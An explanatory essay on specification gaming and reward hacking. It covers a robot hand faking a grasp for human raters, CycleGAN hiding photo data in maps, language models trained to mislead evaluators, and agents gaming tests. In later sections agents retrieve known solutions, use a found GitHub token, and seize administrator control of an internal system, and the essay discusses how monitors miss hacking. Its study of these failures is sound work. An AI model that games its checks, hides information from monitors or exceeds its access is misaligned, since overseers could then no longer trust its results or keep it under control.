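Anyone who watched the *CoastRunners* boat could see that it was not racing, but in 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind reported a robot hand that appeared to be grasping when it was not. The people watching the hand also determined its reward, so a policy that only looked right to them received as much reward as one that was right.

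### Choosing between two clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks whose reward function is hard to write, such as a backflip. They showed a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person picked the better one or called them equal. A neural network called a reward model learned from these choices to predict how much reward the agent should get at each moment. The agent trained on these predicted rewards while people kept comparing new clips.

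If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal totals give each option a predicted 50 percent chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the leading option 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make these predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. The reward model then scores the behaviour that nobody has judged, which is more than 99 percent of the total. Teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

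The formula depends only on which clip people prefer. If they can't tell a real grasp from a fake one, they will pick each about half the time, and the reward model will learn to reward both equally. The agent will then probably settle on whichever is easier.

### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it held its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video.

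This works because an ordinary video does not record distance directly. If the object is 100 centimetres from the camera and the hand stops at 90, the hand looks only 11 percent larger than it would at the object, which is hard to notice without a real grasp for comparison.

The post does not record how anyone noticed. The team may have moved the camera or checked the positions of the hand and the object. Someone may also have seen the hand move away and leave the object behind, although a clip of one or two seconds could easily end before that.

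The team added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. OpenAI gives no further details, but presumably the hand and the object lined up with different lines when they were at different distances. This fixed one illusion, but the method still depended just as much on people's eyesight. OpenAI acknowledges that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of which behaviours look correct. The same limit applies to the small amount of human feedback it had proposed six months earlier as a remedy for the boat.

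### A classifier that a person could correct

Software can misjudge an image that a human viewer would judge correctly. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a real robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. A neural network classifier estimated the probability p that a camera image showed the finished task, and the reward was log p. A probability of 0.1 gave a reward of −2.3, and a probability of 1.0 gave the maximum reward of zero.

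A policy can raise p by finishing the task, or by reaching a position that is unlike any in the classifier's training images and that the classifier wrongly classifies as a success. In the second case, p could be 1.0 even though the image clearly shows the mug far from the coaster.

Singh and colleagues used this difference to correct the classifier. At regular intervals, their system showed the user the image with the highest p since the last question and asked whether the task was done. A policy that exploits the classifier produces images with a high p, so they needed only 25 questions for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book. Their full method also treated images from the robot's own attempts as failures by default. The success rates over ten trials were as follows:

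| Method | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier with questions | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The policies that scored zero in the first row may have failed to learn rather than exploited the classifier. In two of the three simulated tasks, most runs also failed when the agent received a reward only when it actually succeeded.

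Asking these questions would not have exposed the robot hand's fake grasp. A user shown the most convincing image of it would have answered yes, and the grasp would have become another example of success.

### Learned reward against the game score

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games, using recordings of an expert player and choices between clips of about 1.7 seconds. The agents did not receive the game's points as reward, and the researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the networks could not read it. The game still kept score, so the researchers could compare it with the learned reward without having to judge by eye.

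In most of the experiments, a program chose the clip that had earned more points. The reward model therefore received some information about the score, but for less than 1 percent of the agent's experience.

Ibarz and colleagues first plotted the learned reward against the score for stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps of play. If the two differ only in scale and starting point, the dots lie on a straight line. In most games, the reward models trained on the program's choices came reasonably close to this, especially over the longer stretches.

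The researchers then took reward models from successful runs, froze them so that they could not learn any more, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents played much worse than those whose reward models had kept learning. Graphs of the training showed the learned reward rising while the score collapsed. With invented numbers, the pattern looks like this:

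| Stage of training | Learned reward | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 500 |
| Middle | 60 | 2,500 |
| Late | 200 | 100 |

Someone who saw only the learned reward would choose the last agent, which plays worst. Ibarz and colleagues also published videos of the agents, but do not say whether they first noticed the exploits in the scores, the graphs or the play.

The comparison worked because the agents were not training on the score. If they had been, a rising score could have come from an exploit, as it did in *Q\*bert*. The comparison also required a game whose score the researchers trusted. People use learned rewards mainly for tasks that have no such score, so they usually could not make this comparison.

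The first plot showed little sign of the problem because it used play from agents that had trained alongside their reward models, and a new agent gets into different situations. Ibarz and colleagues attributed part of the weakness to timing, since the learned reward matched the game score less closely over short stretches. For example, a reward model might give its reward when the player approaches a key, slightly before the game awards points for taking it. In normal play the totals agree, because the player then takes the key. But an agent that steps back and forth in front of the key could collect the learned reward indefinitely without scoring.

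A mismatch between the two measures does not always mean that the agent is exploiting a mistake. When people made the choices in *Pong* and *Breakout*, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a person penalised deaths, which the game does not do, and the agent became passive. The graph shows that the measures disagree, but somebody has to decide which is closer to what the designers wanted.

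Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploits only when the reward model was frozen. They conclude that a person who keeps giving feedback during training can effectively prevent such exploits in Atari games. That is plausible for exploits that people can see, but most of the feedback in their experiments came from a program that could read the score and was immune to optical illusions. The results are therefore weaker evidence about human evaluators, who can keep approving a fake grasp throughout training.

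### Dots on a roof

In the next case, the images looked right because the data hidden in them was too faint to see. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) studied CycleGAN, a method for translating one kind of image into another. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs.

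The networks were trained to produce images that looked like real maps or photographs, and to recover the original image after a round trip. For a photograph x, the round trip gives G(F(x)), and training minimized the difference between this and x. This was meant to make F represent the photograph's contents properly on the map, for example by drawing a road where there was a road.

A perfect round trip should be impossible, because maps leave out details that photographs show. If a photograph contains 20 buildings and each roof can be light or dark, about a million different photographs (2²⁰) share the same map, so G would have to guess the shade of each roof.

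It did far better than guessing. One photograph, which the networks had not seen in training, showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the generated map, but the dots reappeared in the right places in the reconstructed photograph. G received only the map, so the map had to contain the dots in some form. Chu and colleagues saw the same thing with nearly every photograph they tried.

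They present this as the observation that started the investigation. The problem was visible, but only to someone who compared all three images. The map looked good, and the training was meant to produce a faithful reconstruction. As with Feldt's aircraft brake, the result was suspicious because it was better than it should have been.

Chu and colleagues then increased the local contrast of the generated map, which revealed a fine texture in areas that had looked plain. A real map given the same treatment did not have this texture.

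To find out whether G was using this texture, they added random noise z to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

V = average of |G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))|

They averaged this over 50 photographs. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, was enough to bring V almost to its maximum. Noise that varied smoothly across the image had little effect. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. The hidden data was therefore mostly in tiny differences between neighbouring pixels.

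These tests alone would be weak evidence, since a network can be sensitive to noise even when nothing is hidden in its input. A further test linked particular marks on the map to particular objects. The researchers made two versions of the photograph, each with a tree pasted in a different place on a grass field, and generated a map from each. Subtracting the original map from each new one left a faint pattern for each tree. When they added both patterns to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Adding a pattern to a completely different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code depended on the rest of the image.

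This is specification gaming by the definition used here. The networks satisfied both training aims by hiding the photograph in the map instead of learning how the features of one correspond to those of the other. Checking whether the maps looked good would not have revealed this.

### How often people approve wrong answers

The account of the robot hand does not include how often it fooled people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how often language models did so in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the approach Christiano and colleagues used.

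In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. The evaluators judged the model's outputs on 250 questions per task, from before and after its training, without knowing which version had produced them. Wen and colleagues then calculated how often the evaluators approved wrong outputs, using questions that both versions got wrong.

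| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. Afterwards, evaluators approved about two thirds of the wrong answers to the questions, more than the half they would have approved by tossing a coin. They also spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs than those from before training, so carelessness does not explain the increase in mistaken approvals. Some of the wrong programs were harder to read and passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test.

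The cause of the increase is seriously disputed. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that the training code cut each passage to less than a tenth of its typical length, leaving the model with too little text to work out the answer in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good.

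They repeated the training for the second row of the table with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. They attribute the original result to the missing text, but that cannot be the whole explanation. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern did not return.

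The critics did not repeat the human study, and their findings do not change how often people approved the wrong outputs. They object that ordinary training might not produce such outputs. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect for programs. Wen's team replies there that cutting text is common in practice, and that withholding the passage was meant to imitate people without time to read it.

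The critics became suspicious when they noticed that their retrained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time. An evaluator judging one answer at a time would have no reason to find a confident argument for B odd, because the fault is obvious only when all the answers are counted.

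## How much the discoveries depended on seeing the behaviour

Cases like the *CoastRunners* boat suggest that people found the classical exploits because the behaviour looked absurd. With Krcah's somersaulting pole, however, it seems that people noticed a strange number first and then found the explanation by watching the behaviour.

### Twenty cases side by side

The table below covers the main cases. "Obvious" means that a person without special training would see something wrong at normal speed, "expert only" means that the person would need to know the field, and "hidden" means that finding the problem would take a test, a log or a close reading. These three labels are judgements. "Not stated" means that the primary accounts don't include the information.

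| Case | First signal | Explanation step | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoastRunners* boat | Not stated | Not stated | Obvious |
| Blinking pyramid in *Q\*bert* | Not stated | Watching the agent play | Obvious |
| Paused *Tetris* | Not stated | Watching the program pause another game | Obvious |
| Pinball without flippers | Accounts conflict | Heatmaps and watching | Expert only |
| Sims's falling towers | Not stated | Not stated | Obvious |
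| Simulated creatures with free energy | Not stated | Not stated | Obvious |
| Krcah's somersaulting pole | Jump scores far too high | Watching | Obvious |
| Aircraft brake | Near-perfect scores too early | Tracing one simulated landing | Hidden |
| GenProg's empty list | Not stated | Not stated | Hidden |
| GenProg's deleted answer files | Sudden perfect scores | Inspecting the programs by hand | Hidden |
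| Food-and-poison networks | Almost no connections | Closer analysis | Hidden |
| 23-metre lens system | Not stated | Not stated | Hidden |
| Carbon atoms at one point | Not stated | Not stated | Hidden |
| Piles of rock | An expert's reading of the layouts | The same reading | Expert only |
| Avida organisms | Rising replication rates | Not stated | Hidden |
| NOT gate | Not stated | Unplugging the oscilloscope | Hidden |
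| Evolved radio | Unsteady signal on an oscilloscope | Moving a hand near the circuit | Expert only |
| Sliding agents in Habitat | Unclear | Switching sliding off | Hidden |
| Robot hand | Not stated | Not stated | Hidden |
| CycleGAN's maps | Reconstructions that were too accurate | Adding faint noise, and other tests | Hidden |

The table leaves out solutions that did what their designers wanted, such as the elbow walk and Thompson's tone circuit.

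The first sign of specification gaming is clear in only eight of the 20 cases. Six cases were visually obvious, but the first sign was recorded for only one of them, the pole, and that sign was a number. Watching the behaviour contributed to four of the 12 recorded explanations, and three of those four come from games.

### Recounting the Lehman collection

Those 20 cases come from many kinds of source, so a count within a single collection is a useful check. Lehman and colleagues do not tally how people noticed the exploits in their stories, so the count here is a new one based on their text. It covers the chapters on misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging. Each separate loophole counts once, so the GenProg story counts as three exploits and Ofria's as two. A first signal counts as stated only if the text describes what people noticed before they knew the explanation.

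In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One student entered an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. It won many games by opening with such a move, because its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed. If a program stores every square in a grid, a move 100,000 squares away both horizontally and vertically requires 10 billion squares. At one byte each, that is 10 gigabytes, far more memory than a personal computer had in 1997.

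The other comes from NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train robots that evolve as the game runs. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them walk straight up the walls.

The two chapters also contain two stories about robot arms that do not belong in the count, because both arms completed the task they were scored on and neither gained a false score. One is the arm with the disabled motor. In the other, researchers disabled a robot's gripper to see where the robot could still push a small box. The arm learned to force the fingers open by hitting the box, and then gripped it.

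That leaves 21 exploits.

| First signal in the text | Exploits | Of these, visually obvious |
|---|---|---|
| A surprising number | 6 | 2 |
| Reading the solution | 2 | 0 |
| Watching | 0 | 0 |
| Changing the conditions | 0 | 0 |
| Not stated | 13 | 8 |
| Total | 21 | 10 |

The six numerical signals came from the pole, the deleted answer files, the aircraft brake, both rounds of the Avida experiment and the noughts-and-crosses player. The noughts-and-crosses case is doubtful, because Lehman and colleagues write only that the distant moves led to many wins and that the reason "turned out to be" the crashes. This implies that someone noticed the wins first but does not quite say so. The two signals found by reading came from the food-and-poison networks and the piles of rock.

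Including the two robot arms would bring the totals to 23 exploits, nine stated signals and seven numerical signals, but would not add any exploits that people first noticed by watching the behaviour.

### Did people find them because they looked absurd?

No story in the two chapters gives watching as the first signal of an exploit, which seems to refute the idea that people noticed exploits because they looked absurd. However, 13 of the stories don't give a first signal, and eight of those exploits were visually obvious, compared with two of the eight that have a stated signal.

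Writers may leave out how they noticed an exploit when they saw it happen, because describing the exploit, such as a tower falling over, already describes what they saw. When a puzzling score led to the discovery, the score and its explanation make a story, so writers include both. If so, many of the missing signals were visual, and the count understates how often people found exploits by watching.

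There are too few cases to settle the question. Even if the two were unrelated, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The figures also depend on how the exploits are labelled. Anyone who ran GenProg's "repaired" programs would have seen that they did not work, although there was no movement to watch. Counting all three of GenProg's exploits as obvious changes the figures to 10 of 13 and 3 of 8, but the pattern remains.

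Seeing absurd behaviour could account for at most 11 of the 21 discoveries in these chapters, and possibly for none. The 11 are the eight obvious exploits with no stated signal, the empty list, the sleeping programs and the doubtful noughts-and-crosses player. People must have found the other ten in some other way.

### Did a number come first?

Six of the eight recorded signals were numerical, which is the best evidence that a number usually came first. That order also fits how people worked, since scores appear automatically but someone has to decide to open a recording. The score was probably the first signal for *Q\*bert*, and a number came first for the arm with the disabled motor.

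In other stories in the collection, an odd result also came to light before researchers found the behaviour behind it. Reviewers of a paper about Avida pointed out that some of its data fell into two separate groups. The researchers found that organisms in one group had roughly doubled in length because a mutation made them copy their whole program twice. In another experiment, organisms had to follow a trail but could not sense where it ended, so the researchers expected even the best one to take one step past the end and lose a little fitness. One got a perfect score, and an analysis showed that it was counting its steps. Counting was a legitimate solution, so even a score that looks impossible does not prove that there was an exploit.

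The second half of the claim, that watching then explained the number, is much weaker. Lehman and colleagues say that someone explained the exploit by watching in only one of the six cases with a numerical signal, the pole. Including the disabled motor makes it two of seven. Feldt instead traced a landing through the simulator, and the GenProg researchers inspected programs by hand. Ofria could not have learned by watching that his test inputs never changed.

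Lehman and colleagues advise people who evolve solutions in simulation to "regularly visualize" them, to check that they are valid and reasonable. This takes little time. Watching only the best creature from each of the 100 generations in one of Sims's runs would have taken 17 minutes. Since creatures with an effective exploit come to score highest, that would probably have been enough to catch the falling towers. By the count above, the advice would help with about half of the exploits in the two chapters. For the others, Lehman and colleagues' recommendation to think like an adversary, and look for ways a system could exploit harmless-looking design decisions, is more useful.

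### What the record leaves out

Both counts include only exploits that somebody found. Suppose a fraction a of all exploits are visually obvious, and that people find obvious ones with probability p and the others with probability q. The share of obvious exploits in the record is then

ap / (ap + (1 − a)q)

If half of all exploits are obvious, and people find 90 percent of those but only 20 percent of the rest, then 82 percent of the known exploits will be obvious. Nobody knows the actual rates for the classical work, but as long as obvious exploits are easier to find, their true share is lower than their share of the known exploits. In the Lehman chapters, 10 of the 21 known exploits are obvious, so the true share in similar experiments was probably less than half.

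Exploits with good footage also spread more easily. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, 28 of the 62 entries link to a video or picture, but none of the entries on evolved circuits, program repair or the aircraft brake do. One entry, sourced to a Hacker News comment, describes an evolved image classifier that got the correct labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive, apparently by timing how long they took to load. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells three early examples that all have footage: the boat, the robot hand and a simulated body that slides along the ground.

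Scientific papers leave out many exploits. According to Lehman and colleagues, this is because many researchers regard surprise as too subjective to report, the exploit usually has nothing to do with the research question, and papers conventionally present the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones. Reviewers often punish authors who depart from that convention.

A researcher may also not realise that an oddity is worth reporting. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was studying simulated organisms that kept a costly gene when most others lost it. He read their genomes and found that the gene overlapped with essential ones, so mutations could rarely remove it without doing serious harm. He assumed this was an uninteresting quirk of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that genes overlap in nature too.

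Footage is biased towards exploits that look absurd, while the Lehman collection's focus on surprises biases it towards puzzles that begin with a strange result. The published record is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

Reinforcement learning papers omit most of the reward functions that researchers try. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, each spend an hour designing reward functions this way.

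The task used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. At each step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it then had to return to the water. The goal was to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Each participant chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

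Fifty-three percent of the participants submitted a reward function whose best policy was not the one they wanted.

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

This ranks the states sensibly, but the best policy is to stay hungry and drink at the water forever. An agent that does so earns 0.3 on most steps. If it goes to eat and becomes thirsty, the walk back can take nine steps at −1 each, and it would need 30 steps at the water to earn those nine points back. Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants ranked the states this way, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time.

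The participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each, or about 120 in total, and submitted 30. A paper would normally report only those 30. About half of the participants made at least one change after naming a fault they thought they had found. Some of these small discoveries would have been lost with the discarded versions, though not every change was a response to an exploit, since people also revise rewards to speed up learning.

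Trial and error often failed to expose the fault. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted functions worked, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 people therefore wrote a function that worked for adjacent corners but not for opposite ones. The software picked a layout at random each time a participant trained an agent, and four of the 12 layouts used opposite corners. Someone who trained only the minimum of three agents had about a 30 percent chance of never seeing one of those four, and watching the agents behave well in the other layouts would have given them false confidence in the function.

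The study covers one toy task and one hour of work, so its failure rate may not apply to research projects. But it shows that people with relevant training can miss this kind of fault even in a very small world.

### How people noticed exploits by language models

Many recent cases involve language models working as agents, which write and run code to complete a task. Researchers usually call specification gaming by these agents reward hacking. They seldom have anything to watch, but the software keeps a transcript of the agent's commands, often with its written reasoning.

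Reading a transcript is the nearest equivalent to watching a recording, but it takes far longer. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on software projects with transcripts of a million tokens or more. A million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The researchers therefore used a language model to help analyse all 1,300 runs and give each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marks the first action that looks like an exploit, such as probing the grading code, and 0.85 or more marks a deliberate bypass in the submitted work.

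Such audits find exploits among results that look like ordinary successes. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open-source model whose developers had an automated judge review its 500 passing attempts at a set of 89 computer tasks. The judge flagged 24 attempts, on 10 of the tasks. Discounting those would lower the pass rate from 70.2 to 66.9 percent. In one flagged attempt, the agent accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover, found an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub, and downloaded the solution. The share of flagged successes can be much higher. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark in June 2026. The auditing model judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out.

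Unusual scores still help researchers find specification gaming. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collected 103 runs in which agents had hacked a task without being prompted to. It found them through anomalous scores, searches for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and some automated classification, and people then checked each one. In one run, an agent that had to make a training script run faster skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model.

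METR also estimated how much it had missed, which nobody did for the classical cases. It had presumed another 8,229 runs harmless without checking them by hand, and it expected about 6 percent of those labels, or nearly 500, to be wrong. The mislabelled runs could involve other problem behaviours as well as reward hacking.

METR's best automated monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the problem runs while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the harmless ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how common hacking is. If 10 runs in 1,000 contain a hack, a monitor that catches 85 percent of them will flag eight or nine real hacks and about 50 harmless runs, so people still have to check the results.

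How researchers treat a detected hack can matter as much as finding it. METR (2026) reported a higher detected cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete as measured by how long people take, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating.

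Reading the solution and changing the conditions both work well for coding agents too. An agent that hacks a coding task usually leaves evidence in its code. *EvilGenie* (2025) combines several checks, including human review, tests hidden from the agent, and a detector for edits to the test files. The hidden tests work like the random food order that made the alternating networks fail. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compares the score from a deliberately exploitable checker with the score from a secure one. A gap between the two is a useful warning but does not prove hacking, because an exploitable checker with too few tests can also pass a program with an honest mistake.

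The classical researchers had no written reasoning to use as evidence. The boat's policy, for example, produced only joystick movements. In OpenAI's 2025 study of monitoring reasoning models, which Rogero quotes, one model planned to skip the real work and wrote "Let's hack". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credited an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with detecting many cases of cheating.

However, an agent's reasoning does not reliably reveal hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 runs that two automated judges had both labelled as hacking. In 41 percent of them, the agent's own text neither identified the shortcut nor questioned whether the method was valid. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that monitors miss hacking on coding questions when the reasoning shrinks to short, uninformative phrases. Switching to a much stronger monitor raised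 the paper's two detection measures by only 0.09 and 0.12, on scales that go up to 1.

In METR's 2025 data, monitors detected reward hacking about as well without access to the reasoning as with it, probably because the hack was visible in the code anyway. *OWE-Bench*, an engineering benchmark from November 2026, does not require stated reasoning as evidence, because models reveal such different amounts of it. Language models read every run, and people then checked each counted finding against the commands, the instructions and the grading code.

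Some exploits are still discovered only when something breaks. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI did not know about it until the system crashed in early July.
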